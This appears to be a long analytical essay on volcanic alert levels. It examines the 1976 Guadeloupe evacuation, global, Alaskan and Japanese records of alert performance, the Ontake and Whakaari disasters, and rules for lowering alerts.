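Hincks and colleagues compiled a chronology of the crisis. The observatory normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month, but it recorded 30 in July 1975, nearly 300 in the last seven weeks of the year, and more than 600 a month from March 1976. Michel Feuillard, who ran the observatory, warned the prefect in November 1975 that the unrest could lead to an eruption. The prefect, the French government's representative on the island, asked for a contingency plan the same day.

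Residents felt a dozen earthquakes on the night of March 24, and about 200 people left the area. The authorities tried to calm the rest through the local newspaper. *Les événements de 1976 en Guadeloupe* (De Vanssay, 1979) quotes their assurance that people would have 72 hours to reach safety once an evacuation began. Some residents feared instead that the government would use the volcano as an excuse to stop investing in the area, where the economy was already weak.

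### The unused alert level

The prefect issued the plan on March 29 and made it public in April. It identified the area to evacuate and the reception centers, and left the towns to organize the details. Hincks and colleagues mention a first alert level and a "phase 2", which was the mass evacuation, but they don't say what the first level required. It was presumably a stage of preparation.

Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) write in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* that there was no "well-founded, and accepted" emergency plan before the crisis. That can be true even though the prefect had a plan on file, because officials had drafted it in about two months for a volcano without a geological map. When a risk map arrived in June, Feuillard objected that it exaggerated the danger from pyroclastic flows.

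On the morning of July 8, La Soufrière produced the largest explosion of the crisis. Feuillard had said in April that an eruption was probable in July or August if the unrest continued, but the earthquakes had given no sign that it would happen that day. Ash darkened the area for at least 20 minutes, and about 25,000 people fled without any official order.

The prefect did not activate even the first alert level. Hincks and colleagues don't give his reason, but it may have been Feuillard's advice that day. Feuillard judged that the explosion was stronger than the previous one, in 1956, but that it was phreatic and there was no immediate danger. The prefect evacuated the hospitals and the prison, then on July 10 asked everyone else to return to normal life. Nearly all of them were home by July 22.

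Feuillard's advice was correct, but not using the first alert level was probably a mistake. At least a quarter of the population had already left on their own, and officials didn't tell them what would be a reason to leave again.

### Glass in the ash

Haroun Tazieff, who misjudged Mount St. Helens in 1980, was in charge of volcano observatories in 1976 at the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris (IPGP), which ran the one in Guadeloupe. He had been fairly cautious that spring. In March he called the danger neither imminent nor certain, and in April he said he couldn't rule out a serious outcome. He also complained that the observatory had too few staff and instruments, and advised widening single-lane bridges in case people had to leave.

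In July the government sent Tazieff back with five colleagues, as he records in *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (Tazieff, 1976). He now concluded that no magma was involved, that a large eruption would give warning signs, and that a pyroclastic flow like Pelée's was extremely unlikely. Other scientists disagreed. On July 26 he reassured the prefect and left for Ecuador, suggesting that the prefect call John Tomblin if activity increased again.

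Tomblin, who later devised the alert stages at Rabaul, ran the seismic research unit in Trinidad. On August 10 he estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption. Together these give about a 12% chance of a large eruption.

Two days later, scientists looked at new ash under a microscope and reported that 40% of it was fresh glass, a sign of new magma. Officials began moving people out on August 12. Robert Brousse, who headed the government's scientific commission, arrived the next day and agreed with Feuillard and Tomblin that an eruption could be imminent. On August 15 the three scientists told officials that the process was irreversible, and at 8:40 that morning the prefect ordered phase 2. By 9 p.m. the last 40,000 people had left without injury, except for about 2,000 who refused to go.

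Public statements became much more confident than Tomblin's estimates. Brousse said on the radio that a catastrophe was coming. On August 16, after the strongest earthquake of the crisis, he expected a 30-megaton explosion, and the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

Scientists made two mistakes about the glass in the ash. Feuillard and colleagues explain that those who hastily examined the samples at the observatory had confused clumps of clay with glass. The ash did contain some unaltered glass, but less than 10%. Geologists later found similar material in the ground around the volcano, which showed that this glass was old. Hincks and colleagues trace it to pumice from the eruption of about 1530, which the steam explosions had thrown out again.

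### The quarrel

Tazieff returned on August 29 and publicly contradicted Brousse. The next day, the second-largest explosion of the crisis injured him at the summit, where he had gone with Claude Allègre, the new director of IPGP. On August 31, Tazieff said that people could safely go back to work during the day. The same day, other scientists reported that the latest ash was 85% glass.

Allègre (1976) wrote to Tazieff on September 6 that he was personally taking over the volcano observatories for the time being. On September 15, Allègre and a colleague reported that the evidence ruled out any optimistic interpretation. Four days later, Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States reported that ash from July 8 contained no fresh glass. Allègre passed this finding on to the prefect the next day.

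Tazieff kept attacking the institute over the error. On October 27 its scientific board dismissed him as head of the observatories, and he resigned from IPGP. The same day, the leader of the institute's own team in Guadeloupe reported no evidence of magma and no elevated immediate risk.

In 1999, the international association of volcanologists published guidelines on how scientists should behave in a crisis, *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* (Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues, 1999). The guidelines name no volcanoes, but much of their advice fits Guadeloupe closely. Aramaki and Barberi, who helped write them, had been on the international committee that reviewed the Guadeloupe crisis in November 1976.

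They recommend that scientists settle in advance who leads the team and who speaks for it. Visiting scientists should ask whether the local team wants their help, because their presence can make local experts look inadequate. Everyone should share data promptly and write down important statements before making them. The team should also weigh the risk of fieldwork, partly because scientists who go near a crater may unintentionally reassure residents.

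The best-known recommendation from Newhall and colleagues is that scientists speak publicly with a single voice. In August 1976 this could have made things worse, because the single voice would probably have been Brousse's and the mistake about the glass might have gone unchallenged for longer. To allow for disagreement, they also suggest polling the team on the probability of each outcome and having a neutral spokesperson explain any serious differences that remain. In Guadeloupe that might have produced a statement that most of the team feared an eruption, that one senior member did not, and that another laboratory was checking the glass. Officials could have used that statement more easily than they could choose between two famous men.

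### Was the forecast wrong?

Brousse and the prefect were clearly wrong to treat a disaster as nearly certain. Tomblin's estimate of one in eight was a much better forecast, since it is consistent with the volcano later quieting down.

Tazieff was right that there would be no magmatic eruption, and right about the glass. Several of his reasons have aged badly, however. Beauducel and Besson set them against later evidence:

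| Tazieff's argument in 1976 | What scientists learned later |
|---|---|
| La Soufrière had no violent eruptions on record and few pyroclastic flow deposits | Geologists found evidence of repeated dome eruptions, collapses and sideways blasts |
| Caribbean volcanoes such as the one on Montserrat often had earthquake swarms without erupting | St. Vincent erupted in 1979, and Montserrat in 1995 |
| The earthquakes were not moving upward | A 1979 study found that they were |

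The earthquakes climbed from about six kilometers deep toward the surface within minutes or hours. Feuillard and colleagues think that hot gas from a magma chamber opened the cracks, and that any magma that rose did not get far. They call the crisis a "still-born magmatic eruption", and most specialists now accept some version of this. Feuillard and Allègre had both opposed Tazieff, so they had an interest in showing that magma was involved. But later studies of chlorine in the hot springs also point to magma. A rival explanation from 1992 requires no change in the magma. In this account, minerals sealed off pockets of groundwater, which heated up until they burst.

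If the majority view is right, Tazieff was wrong to say that magma played no part, but he correctly predicted what would happen at the surface. He could not have known the outcome from the evidence he had. Beauducel and Besson report that he announced there was no risk at all to the population, which was about as overconfident as the prefect's figure of 1 in 10,000.

### Was it reasonable to evacuate?

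In 2007, seven volcanologists met in Bristol for two days to work out what probabilities the evidence from 1976 would have supported. They estimated how likely each sign would be with and without rising magma, and Hincks and colleagues used these estimates in the belief network for the crisis.

*A Bayesian Belief Network for a retrospective analysis of the 1976 Guadeloupe volcanic crisis* (2007) summarizes the experts' answers. Their middle estimate was that magma intruding at depth had a 10% chance of rising further within three months, but the range was very wide, from about 0.1% to 67%. They thought scientists would detect sulfur dioxide 69% of the time if magma was rising and 50% of the time if it was not, so finding it would hardly have changed the odds. Fresh glass would have been much stronger evidence, with a 79% chance of being found if magma was rising and 16% if it was not. Frequent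 earthquakes were a good sign that magma was moving at depth, but did not show whether it would erupt.

For August 31, 1976, the network gave a mean probability of about 50% for no eruption in the next three months and 40% for a magmatic eruption or a magmatic blast. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2013), in *Using Bayesian Belief Networks and event trees for volcanic hazard assessment*, report that the range around the 50% estimate was 80 percentage points wide. Hincks and colleagues conclude that nobody had good grounds for calling either outcome much more likely than the other, and that the decision to evacuate was rational.

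There is some reason to doubt the 40% figure. It counts the false report of fresh glass as evidence, which is fair when judging what officials believed at the time but not when judging the volcano itself. That error doesn't explain most of the figure, though, because the network's middle estimate had already reached 30% in July, after the first explosion. The network also did badly at predicting steam (phreatic) explosions. It gave one only about a 10% chance, but nine more followed within three months. Hincks and colleagues acknowledge that the network didn't account for earlier explosions.

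Hincks and colleagues admit that the experts could not fully return to the thinking of 1976, and that the later study of rising earthquakes may have influenced their answers. One member of the team had worked in Guadeloupe during the crisis, and another had later run its observatory. Knowing that the volcano quieted down could have lowered the experts' estimates, while knowing about Mount St. Helens, Pinatubo and Montserrat, where steam explosions led to magmatic eruptions, could have raised them. Breaking the problem into 62 separate questions makes it harder to steer the final answer, but doesn't remove the bias. Hincks and colleagues think that some of the probabilities may be too high, especially for a blast.

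Hindsight affects critics of the evacuation as well. In *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, Woo points out that people tend to judge decisions by how they turned out. If La Soufrière had erupted magma in September, few people would now call the evacuation excessive, even though the prefect would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

Tomblin's estimate is a better guide, because he made it before the evacuation and two days before the glass report. The evacuation has to be worth its cost at his odds of one in eight, and that cost was very high. Hincks and colleagues, citing French works by Lepointe and Blérald, put it at 60% of "the total annual per capita Gross Domestic Product". This almost certainly means 60% of the island's total annual output, although "per capita" literally makes it an amount per person. They also cite an estimate of $342 million in 1976 dollars,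 from a 2002 paper by Kokelaar. If the two figures describe the same cost, Guadeloupe's annual output was about $570 million. Neither figure includes uninsured belongings or lost livestock.

The evacuation cost $342 million, or about $4,700 for each of 73,000 people. In a large eruption, it would have saved 10% of them if the assumption Marzocchi and Woo made for Vesuvius also held in Guadeloupe.

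| Chance of a large eruption | Lives saved on average | Cost per life saved, in 1976 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 (Tomblin) | About 900 | About $375,000 |
| 40% (the 2007 experts) | About 2,900 | About $117,000 |

Adjusted for inflation, the cost per life at Tomblin's odds of one in eight is close to the value that Marzocchi and Woo used. By this rough calculation, the full evacuation was roughly break-even at those odds and clearly worthwhile at 40%. But the calculation counts the cost of the whole evacuation, and people who left on August 15 expected to be gone for a few days. The decision that morning looks better than break-even because officials could still have ended the evacuation early.

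Waiting for clearer signs would have been dangerous. Officials had planned on three days to empty the area, and pyroclastic flows had twice begun within two days of the start of a Caribbean eruption. Beauducel and Besson count between 53 and 186 days from the first steam explosion to the appearance of magma at Mount St. Helens, Pinatubo, Unzen in Japan and Montserrat. The evacuation in Guadeloupe came 38 days after the first explosion there. Because all four of the other volcanoes erupted magma, they can't be used to estimate how likely that was in Guadeloupe. But the five weeks before the evacuation were not quiet, and the delays at the other volcanoes show that even five quiet weeks would have proved little.

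Politics also played a part. In May the French president had visited and asked for a zero-risk policy, or "zero fatality" in Beauducel and Besson's version. An official can aim for no deaths and still compare dangers and costs, whereas zero risk would justify an evacuation at any probability. The prefect plainly didn't follow a zero-risk policy in July, when he asked people to go home. But the president's request made it much harder to defend leaving people in place once three scientists had called for an evacuation. The evidence could support evacuating even without that request.

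### Did it last too long?

Officials reopened the area in stages between September and December.

| Date | What scientists reported | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| September 6 | A new map shows much less danger in two outer towns, Capesterre and Vieux-Habitants | Let people into most areas during the day to work |
| September 15 | Major events are likely within weeks or months | Allowed day and night access to a safe area in Capesterre and Vieux-Habitants |
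| September 19–21 | No fresh glass and no new magmatic gas | Installed warning sirens by September 28 |
| October 4 | | Extended day and night access to Trois-Rivières and much of Gourbeyre |
| October 8–14 | Feuillard supports reopening a large area; a sudden major eruption has become less likely | Asked for an international committee |
| October 27 | No evidence of magma | Opened the town of Basse-Terre in the daytime without permits |
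| November 15–18 | The committee finds little direct risk and recommends that people return | Announced that all areas would reopen on December 1 |
| December 15 | | Ended the evacuation |

Officials reopened the outer towns within a reasonable time. People could return to work there from September 6 and stay overnight in the safe area in Capesterre and Vieux-Habitants from September 15. In his report that same day, Allègre still warned that major events were likely within weeks or months.

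The evacuation is harder to judge for the towns closest to the volcano. By late September, scientists had lost their strongest evidence for magma, yet people from Saint-Claude and Basse-Terre had to wait more than two months longer to go home. But the observatory recorded more than 2,300 earthquakes in October, about 150 times the normal number, and four explosions occurred in the first ten days of November. An official who had just learned that the glass finding was a mistake could reasonably have wanted a second opinion before sending people back to towns below an active volcano. However, the prefect didn't ask for the committee until October 8, and it met five weeks later. If he had asked in August, when the scientists were already contradicting each other, the evacuees might have gone home a month or more earlier.

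The committee endorsed the August evacuation without deciding whether magma was involved. It concluded only that the direct risk had fallen to a level people could live with. La Soufrière exploded nine more times from January to March 1977, after people had returned, and some of these explosions were among the largest of the crisis. Ash contaminated drinking water, but nobody died. The return was therefore a reasonable risk too, even though officials had accepted more visible activity in January than they had in August.

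Published figures for the length of the evacuation range from four to six months. Officially it lasted exactly four, but some people stayed away longer. In late November, residents of Saint-Claude and Basse-Terre were reluctant to go back while ash was still falling.

### Basse-Terre and the loss of trust

The town of Basse-Terre, the island's capital, never recovered economically from the evacuation. Komorowski and colleagues write that the government had already planned to move the town's banana port to Pointe-à-Pitre, the main commercial city, and that the evacuation strengthened this policy. Residents had feared something close to this in March 1976, and many still believe that officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

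De Vanssay surveyed evacuees two years after their return and received 400 usable questionnaires. She found that the crisis had not been a true disaster, since nobody had died and little property was destroyed, but that some people had suffered the psychological effects of one. For *Vivre avec la mémoire de la catastrophe* (2020), Reghezza-Zitt, Benitez and Devès interviewed 60 people four decades later, most of them women who had been young adults in 1976, and found that they still remembered the crisis as a catastrophe.

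Gillet, Daudé and colleagues (2023) report in *La Soufrière de Guadeloupe* that surveys in 2020 and 2021 found many residents did not know the evacuation procedures and distrusted the government. The 1976 crisis can't explain all of this distrust and lack of knowledge, but it makes another evacuation harder. La Soufrière has shown renewed unrest since 1992. Beauducel and Besson warn that if magma rose in 1976, it may have stopped only about two kilometers below the surface, and the next eruption could come with weaker warning signs.

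## How often do alert levels match what the volcano does?

Assessing how alert levels usually perform requires a record of the alert level at the start of many eruptions, including small ones that hardly anyone noticed, not just famous cases like Pinatubo and Guadeloupe. Winson, Costa and colleagues compiled such a record in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (2014).

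### The global count

Winson and colleagues started with 291 eruptions at 133 volcanoes. They kept the eruptions where the observatory already used alert levels and the records had no gaps, and dropped volcanoes that had been erupting continuously for more than ten years. This left 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. Italy and Iceland are missing because they published no levels or the team couldn't get the records.

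The team then tracked the alert level from 30 days before each eruption until the eruption ended. A 60-day window gave the same results.

| Category | What the alert level did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Did not rise before or during the eruption | 75 |
| Too late | First rose after the eruption had begun | 76 |
| Premature | Rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost | Rose before the eruption, but not to a high level | 28 |
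| Timely | Rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 |
| Unrest without eruption | Rose and later fell, with no eruption in the next 30 days | About 59 |

The article gives the number of missed eruptions as 76 in one place, but the total is 194 only if there were 75. For unrest without eruption, it gives only a percentage, 33% of all alerts, or about 59 alerts.

Winson and colleagues count "almost" and "timely" alerts as appropriate. These make up 38 of 194 eruptions, or just under 20% (the article gives 19%). This count is generous, because in many of the "almost" cases the level had risen only one step above background. In 151 cases, or 78%, the alert level had not risen before the eruption began.

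Some of those 151 missed cases may be less serious than they sound. Winson and colleagues say that the level in these cases "usually remained low", so at some volcanoes it was presumably already raised. An observatory that keeps a restless volcano at a raised level for years has warned people, but a count of recent rises doesn't include that warning.

The article also gives a much higher figure, 55%, for the share of alerts that were appropriate. It leaves out the 75 missed eruptions because they had no alert, which raises the score from 38 of 194 to 38 of 119, or 32%. It then counts all 59 episodes of unrest without eruption as appropriate, which gives 97 of 178. With the missed eruptions included, the result is 97 of 253, or 38%. For someone who lives near a volcano and wants to know whether the level will go up before an eruption, the relevant figure is 38 of 194, or about one in five.

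Unrest without eruption can arguably be counted as a success, because a raised level is supposed to express unrest, and Winson and colleagues checked the reports and found that these volcanoes had been restless. But by that standard, no alert could count against an observatory merely because nothing followed. Of the roughly 102 alerts issued before any eruption had started, 59 ended without one. This doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because the study doesn't separate alerts that warned of an eruption from those that only reported unrest. It also has no data on what the alerts cost.

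### Which eruptions get a warning

Alert levels matched what the volcano did more often for large eruptions and for volcanoes with a closed vent. Magma below a closed vent has to break rock to reach the surface, which causes earthquakes that seismometers can record. At an open-vent volcano, magma already has a clear path to the surface and gas escapes all the time.

| Group | Eruptions | Missed | Timely |
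|---|---|---|---|
| VEI 2 or less | 154 | 42% | 3% |
| VEI 3 | 34 | 26% | 12% |
| VEI 4 or more | 6 | 33% | 33% |
| Open vent | About 147 | 43% | 3% |
| Closed vent | About 47 | 22% | 10% |

The percentages for timely alerts are based on ten eruptions, only two of which were VEI 4 or more. For the larger eruptions, combining "almost" and "timely" is safer and gives about 30% for VEI 3 and above. Closed-vent volcanoes also had more alerts that ended without an eruption, 42% against 28%, probably because magma often rises several times before it reaches the surface.

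Better instruments seem to help a lot. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, the alert level rose appropriately before 14% of eruptions. At those with three or four seismometers, plus GPS and gas measurements, it did so before 43%. The share was about 50% at the best-equipped volcanoes, but there were only four of them.

The size of this effect is uncertain, partly because Winson and colleagues couldn't find out what equipment each volcano had when it erupted, so they used the most recent information. Observatories also tend to put their best equipment on dangerous volcanoes near towns, where scientists may be quicker to raise the alert level. In one unnamed country, levels rose appropriately before 45% of eruptions at volcanoes with more than a million people within 30 kilometers, and before about 21% at the others. The worldwide figures show no clear link with population.

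### Alaska's record

Alaska is a better test of monitoring because its observatory knows when each network was working. *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes between 1989 and 2017. Most of the researchers worked for the observatory they were judging. The study counted any formal warning before an eruption as a success, even a rise to Yellow.

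| Alaskan eruptions | Warned of in advance |
|---|---|
| All | 9 of 53 |
| No working local seismic network | 2 of 32 |
| Working local seismic network | 7 of 21 |
| Working network, VEI 3 or more, over 15 years since the last eruption began | 4 of 4 |
| Working network, less than 15 years since the last eruption began | 3 of 16 |

The observatory warned of all four eruptions in this group (Redoubt in 1989 and 2009, Spurr in 1992 and Augustine in 2005) between 18 hours and 130 days ahead. These eruptions matter most to aircraft, so the overall success rate of 17% makes the observatory look less useful than it is.

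Eruptions at frequently active volcanoes are much harder to forecast. Pavlof erupted seven times in this period, and the observatory did not forecast the start of any of these eruptions, probably because magma rises through the volcano's hot, open conduit without putting much pressure on the surrounding rock. Okmok had a dense seismic network in 2008, but clear warning earthquakes began less than two hours before its VEI 4 eruption.

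Cameron and colleagues also looked at what happened when alert levels were raised. Since 1990 the observatory had raised a monitored volcano from Green to Yellow 31 times. Six of these changes came before an eruption, and eight came when one was already in progress. The other 17 had no eruption or an uncertain one. Yellow in Alaska has therefore been a fairly weak sign of an eruption, which is consistent with its definition.

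Alert levels have risen to Red without an eruption only at Spurr, in October and November 1992, when the observatory twice said a large eruption was likely within 24 to 48 hours.

### Japan's record

Japan has a higher success rate and many more warnings without an eruption. In the preprint *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, Takagi and Yamasato reviewed 69 periods of unrest between December 2007 and March 2025. Takagi works for the Japan Meteorological Agency, which issues a warning whenever it raises a volcano's alert level from 1 to 2 or higher. An eruption followed 14 warnings, no eruption followed 45 others, and 10 eruptions came without a warning.

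They combine these into a threat score, a measure that weather forecasters use:

threat score = hits / (hits + warnings without eruption + misses)

Japan's threat score is 14 divided by 69, or 0.20. Takagi and Yamasato call this consistent with the 19% that Winson and colleagues found, but the 19% is the share of eruptions that had a warning. Alerts without an eruption lower the threat score but don't affect that share. Japan warned of 14 of 24 eruptions, or 58%. The threat score for the 2014 global data would be about 0.15.

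Even this comparison is rough, because Takagi and Yamasato count a whole period of unrest as one hit, however many eruptions it contains, while the global study counts eruptions separately. Still, Japan's 58% is far above the global study's 20%, and Japan seems to have achieved this partly by warning often. About three-quarters of its warnings (45 of 59) came without an eruption.

The high share is partly deliberate. Suppose a volcano has erupted three times, and the number of earthquakes per day peaked at 60, 70 and 30 before those eruptions. The agency would set the criterion for level 2 at 30 a day, so that it would have given a warning before all three. It would do so even if the volcano had once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting.

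About half of the volcanoes with alert levels have no observed eruption. For some of these, the agency borrows criteria from a similar volcano, and for others it uses the most abnormal reading on record.

Criteria based on past eruptions can fail when a volcano behaves differently. Asamayama, one of Japan's most active volcanoes, erupted twice in August 2019 without first showing its usual swelling and gas, and it was still at level 1 when the first eruption began. Seismologists later found that about a week before each eruption, one type of shallow earthquake had nearly stopped while another had become more frequent. They think part of the conduit was blocked and pressure was building behind the blockage. The agency added this pattern to its criteria in 2024.

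Takagi and Yamasato calculate that the new rule would have given 75 hours' notice of the first eruption. But they chose its thresholds by trial and error to fit these two eruptions, so the rule still needs to be tested on the next one.

### Should observatories raise levels more freely?

Winson and colleagues found 151 missed or late alerts and only five premature ones, and conclude that observatories "need not worry too much" about issuing alerts prematurely. Woo, a co-author, had already argued for evacuating even when the probability of an eruption is fairly low.

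The comparison with five makes the margin look much larger than it is, because "premature" covers only alerts that ended too soon before an eruption. Alerts that turned out to be unnecessary are among the 59 cases of unrest without eruption. Even 59 is far fewer than 151, so the advice may still be right.

Raising the level more readily also can't help when there are no signs to detect. Many of the missed eruptions were small steam explosions or came from open vents, with few detectable signs or none. An observatory could warn ahead of every eruption at a volcano like Pavlof only by keeping the level raised all the time. The Alaska observatory does nearly this at Cleveland, which it has kept at Yellow or Orange for months or years at a time. This causes little disruption on a remote island, but pilots learn little from it about the risk on any particular day.

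The cost-loss threshold is the best guide here. Of the 136 level changes in Japan that Takagi and Yamasato count, 95 were to level 2, which affects only the area around the crater, and just four were to level 4 or 5. Most warnings therefore closed paths to hikers but did not require towns to evacuate. If a warning causes so little disruption, it is worth issuing even when an eruption is unlikely. This argument is much weaker for levels that trigger an evacuation, especially if repeated alarms make people less willing to leave.

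### Has performance improved?

It has improved a little, and more clearly in detecting eruptions than in forecasting them.

In the global data, most years from 2004 onward had a success rate above 20%, and from 2005 there were about one or more alerts per eruption. Winson and colleagues call the improvement modest and can't tell whether it came from better instruments or from scientists becoming more willing to raise the level.

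Alaska's numbers are too small to show a trend in forecasting. In a count from the list of eruptions in Cameron and colleagues, the observatory warned of 5 of 41 eruptions before 2008 and 4 of 12 from then on. But at volcanoes with a working seismic network, the rate fell from 5 of 12 to 2 of 9. The whole gain came from two eruptions at volcanoes without one. At Kasatochi in 2008, the earthquakes were strong enough for stations on other islands to record them, and at Shishaldin in 2014, satellites and a webcam picked up heat and steam. The lower rate at monitored volcanoes doesn't show that the observatory got worse, since four of the nine later eruptions were at Pavlof.

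Before 2008, the observatory took an average of six days to report an unforecast eruption at a volcano without a seismic network, and two days at one with a network. At monitored volcanoes, the delay has since fallen to about six hours. The last Alaskan eruption that the observatory failed to report at all was in 2002. Faster reports help pilots, who can fly around an ash cloud, but they don't help a person standing beside the crater.

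### Ontake, 2014

On September 27, 2014, Ontake, a popular hiking mountain in central Japan, erupted while its alert level was 1, the lowest of five. The small eruption killed 63 people, including five whose bodies were never found. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's guide to its alert criteria for the volcano, *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準とその解説* (2025), all four of Ontake's eruptions since 1979 were steam-driven (phreatic) and none was large.

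The agency's criteria for level 2 included 50 volcanic earthquakes in a day, and Ontake had exceeded that with 52 on September 10 and 85 on September 11. But according to a note beside the criteria, they were a guide, and officials were to consider the other data too. The officials compared the unrest with the last eruption, in 2007, and it looked weaker. These details come from a 2024 judgment of the Tokyo High Court, published by the Courts of Japan.

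| Sign | Before the 2007 eruption | Before the 2014 eruption |
|---|---|---|
| Most earthquakes in a day | 164 | 85 |
| Time from the rise in earthquakes to the eruption | About three months | 17 days |
| Tremor | Began about two months ahead | None until the day of the eruption |
| Swelling | Confirmed | Possible, but less than a centimeter |

Ontake had also passed 50 earthquakes a day in 1988 and 1992 without erupting. On September 17 the agency told outside experts by email that it didn't plan to raise the level unless something changed. None objected. One professor later testified that he had felt uneasy about the email but didn't know enough to argue against it.

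On September 25, two days before the eruption, someone at the agency's weekly meeting pointed out that GPS stations seemed to be moving away from the summit, but the alert level stayed at 1. The movement was no larger than the normal noise in the data, and the station closest to the summit didn't fit the pattern.

Relatives of five of the dead sued in January 2017. The Japan Times (2017) reported that they argued the agency should have raised the alert to level 2, which would have put the area near the crater off limits. The district court agreed that officials had breached their duty, but it wasn't convinced that this had caused the deaths, so the families lost.

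The families lost again in October 2024, when the High Court found no breach at all. According to a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice, the court's test was that keeping the level at 1 would have been unlawful only if the decision was markedly unreasonable by the standards of volcanology at the time. The court thought it reasonable to compare the unrest with 2007. It also held that a warning must rest on observations that point to a dangerous event, so being unable to rule out swelling was not enough. The families appealed to the Supreme Court.

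The High Court was probably right that the officials weren't wildly unreasonable, but that doesn't make level 1 the best choice. The judgment describes three earlier swarms that reached 50 earthquakes a day, one of which ended in an eruption. Three cases give only a very rough estimate of the odds, but closing the area around a crater for a few weeks would be worthwhile even if the odds were far lower than one in three. The officials were asking whether an eruption was likely, but a modest chance was enough to justify such a small precaution.

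### Why people read a low level as a promise

In 2014 Japan's official keyword for alert level 1, the lowest on its scale, was "normal". A hiker who looked up Ontake that September would have found that word, suggesting that nothing was going on. Because Japan doesn't subdivide level 1, the alert was the same after 85 earthquakes in a day as it had been in August. In the Philippines, by contrast, the alert level at several volcanoes can rise from 0 to 1 for unrest that scientists don't expect to end in an eruption.

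A low alert level is partly reassuring because eruptions are rare, and on almost any given day a volcano at its lowest level will not erupt. But the level does not always rise before an eruption. In the global study, it was raised appropriately before about one eruption in five, and less often before small eruptions than large ones. People in a town ten kilometers away can usually accept this risk because a small eruption won't reach them. At the crater, a small eruption is deadly and people have no time to leave.

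Japan changed both the wording of its alert levels and the rules for setting them. According to Nagano Prefecture's account of the reforms, *噴火を契機とした御嶽山の火山防災対策*, a government working group recommended continuously monitoring 50 volcanoes instead of 47 and replacing "normal" with a reminder that the volcano is active. The agency deleted the note that had let officials use their judgment, so meeting any one criterion now means level 2. From 2016 it revised and published the criteria for all its volcanoes.

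The Japan Meteorological Agency tightened Ontake's alert-level criteria again in May 2025. Its *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準の主な変更点* (2025) sets the threshold at 50 earthquakes in any 24 hours or 100 in ten days. The unrest of September 2014 would have met both conditions within two days.

Fixed criteria will mean more warnings without an eruption, and Ontake had already had one by then. Earthquakes there increased from December 2024 and died down in February, and the Japan Meteorological Agency lowered the volcano from level 2 to level 1 on May 20, 2025. Its notice, *御嶽山の火山活動解説資料* (2025), still warns of sudden bursts of ash inside the crater and advises climbers to bring helmets. A zone of about 500 meters around the crater stays closed even at level 1. This closure is probably the most useful of the changes, because it protects people from eruptions that nobody predicts.

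### Whakaari, 2019

Raising the alert level doesn't protect anyone if people carry on as before. At Whakaari, also called White Island, tour companies used to take visitors up to the crater lake. On November 18, 2019, GNS Science, which monitors New Zealand's volcanoes, raised the island's alert level from 1 to 2, the highest level on the country's scale before an eruption begins. The tours continued, and on December 9 the volcano erupted, killing 22 of the 47 people on the island.

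By the 2014 study's standards, this alert would have counted as appropriate. The level had gone up three weeks before the eruption, within the 30-day window, and 2 was the highest level possible without an eruption. But 2 on a scale that runs to 5 doesn't look alarming, and Whakaari had been at that level before without harming anyone. GNS Science had also written in a bulletin six days before the eruption that the current activity posed no direct hazard to visitors. That described the activity at the time, but a tour guide could easily have taken it as permission to land.

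New Zealand's alert levels don't trigger closures by themselves, and this is common. *VALID*, a database from the international association of volcanologists (IAVCEI), covers 92 alert-level systems in 32 countries, and only about 29% of those systems are linked to evacuations, closures or limits on land use. Without such a link, someone else has to decide who may go near the crater. On Whakaari, which is privately owned, the tour companies decided this day to day.

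The courts had trouble deciding who was responsible. New Zealand's workplace safety regulator charged 13 companies, agencies and individuals. Several tour operators pleaded guilty. GNS Science also pleaded guilty, but its charge concerned the safety of the helicopter pilots who flew its staff to the island, not the alert level. In 2023 a court convicted the company through which the island's owners licensed the tours. The High Court overturned the conviction in 2025, finding that the company had only granted access to the land and did not control what happened there.

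Tours to the island stopped after the disaster. Whakaari erupted again on March 24, 2026, sending ash about 1,300 meters above the vent. The Watchers' *Eruption at White Island raises Alert Level to 3* (2026) reports that the authorities raised the level to 3 after the eruption had begun, and that further explosions remained possible with little or no warning.

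## What happens when a high alert drags on, and how is it lowered?

Deciding when to lower an alert level is usually harder than deciding to raise it. Scientists can't simply lower the level when the readings fall, because activity sometimes drops just before an eruption. If the volcano erupts after officials lower the level, the victims may be people they have just told to go home. But every extra week at a high level keeps people away from their farms, jobs and schools, and they lose income and patience. At Pinatubo in 1992, Punongbayan and colleagues found it easier to raise concern about the volcano than to moderate it.

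### Fixed waiting times

A stand-down rule sets in advance how long activity must stay low before the alert level comes down. Pinatubo's scale had such rules from its introduction in May 1991, and PHIVOLCS lengthened the waiting periods in December 1992.

| Change of level | Wait under the 1991 rules | Wait under the 1992 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | None given | 12 hours |
| 4 to 3 | 1 week | 2 weeks (the level may also go straight to 2) |
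| 3 to 2 | 72 hours | 2 weeks |

The wait starts when activity falls to the next lower level. It guards against what the scientists called a "lull before the storm".

The USGS rules for Long Valley, a restless caldera in California, have the same short wait for the highest level. A Red condition expires one day after activity falls below the threshold, Orange after 7 days and Yellow after 14. Longer waits at lower levels make sense because going from Red to Orange leaves most precautions in place, while going from Yellow to Green ends nearly all of them.

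A two-week wait before lowering an alert protects people only from a lull shorter than two weeks. Pinatubo's lull in June 1991 lasted little more than a day, so even the original rules would have kept the alert in place through it.

After the 1991 eruption, PHIVOLCS waited much longer than its rules required before lowering Pinatubo's alert level. It kept the volcano at Level 5 from June 9 until September 4, then went straight to Level 3. The year's last explosion, a small one, happened that same day. PHIVOLCS waited another three months, until December 4, to move from Level 3 to Level 2, although the minimum wait was 72 hours.

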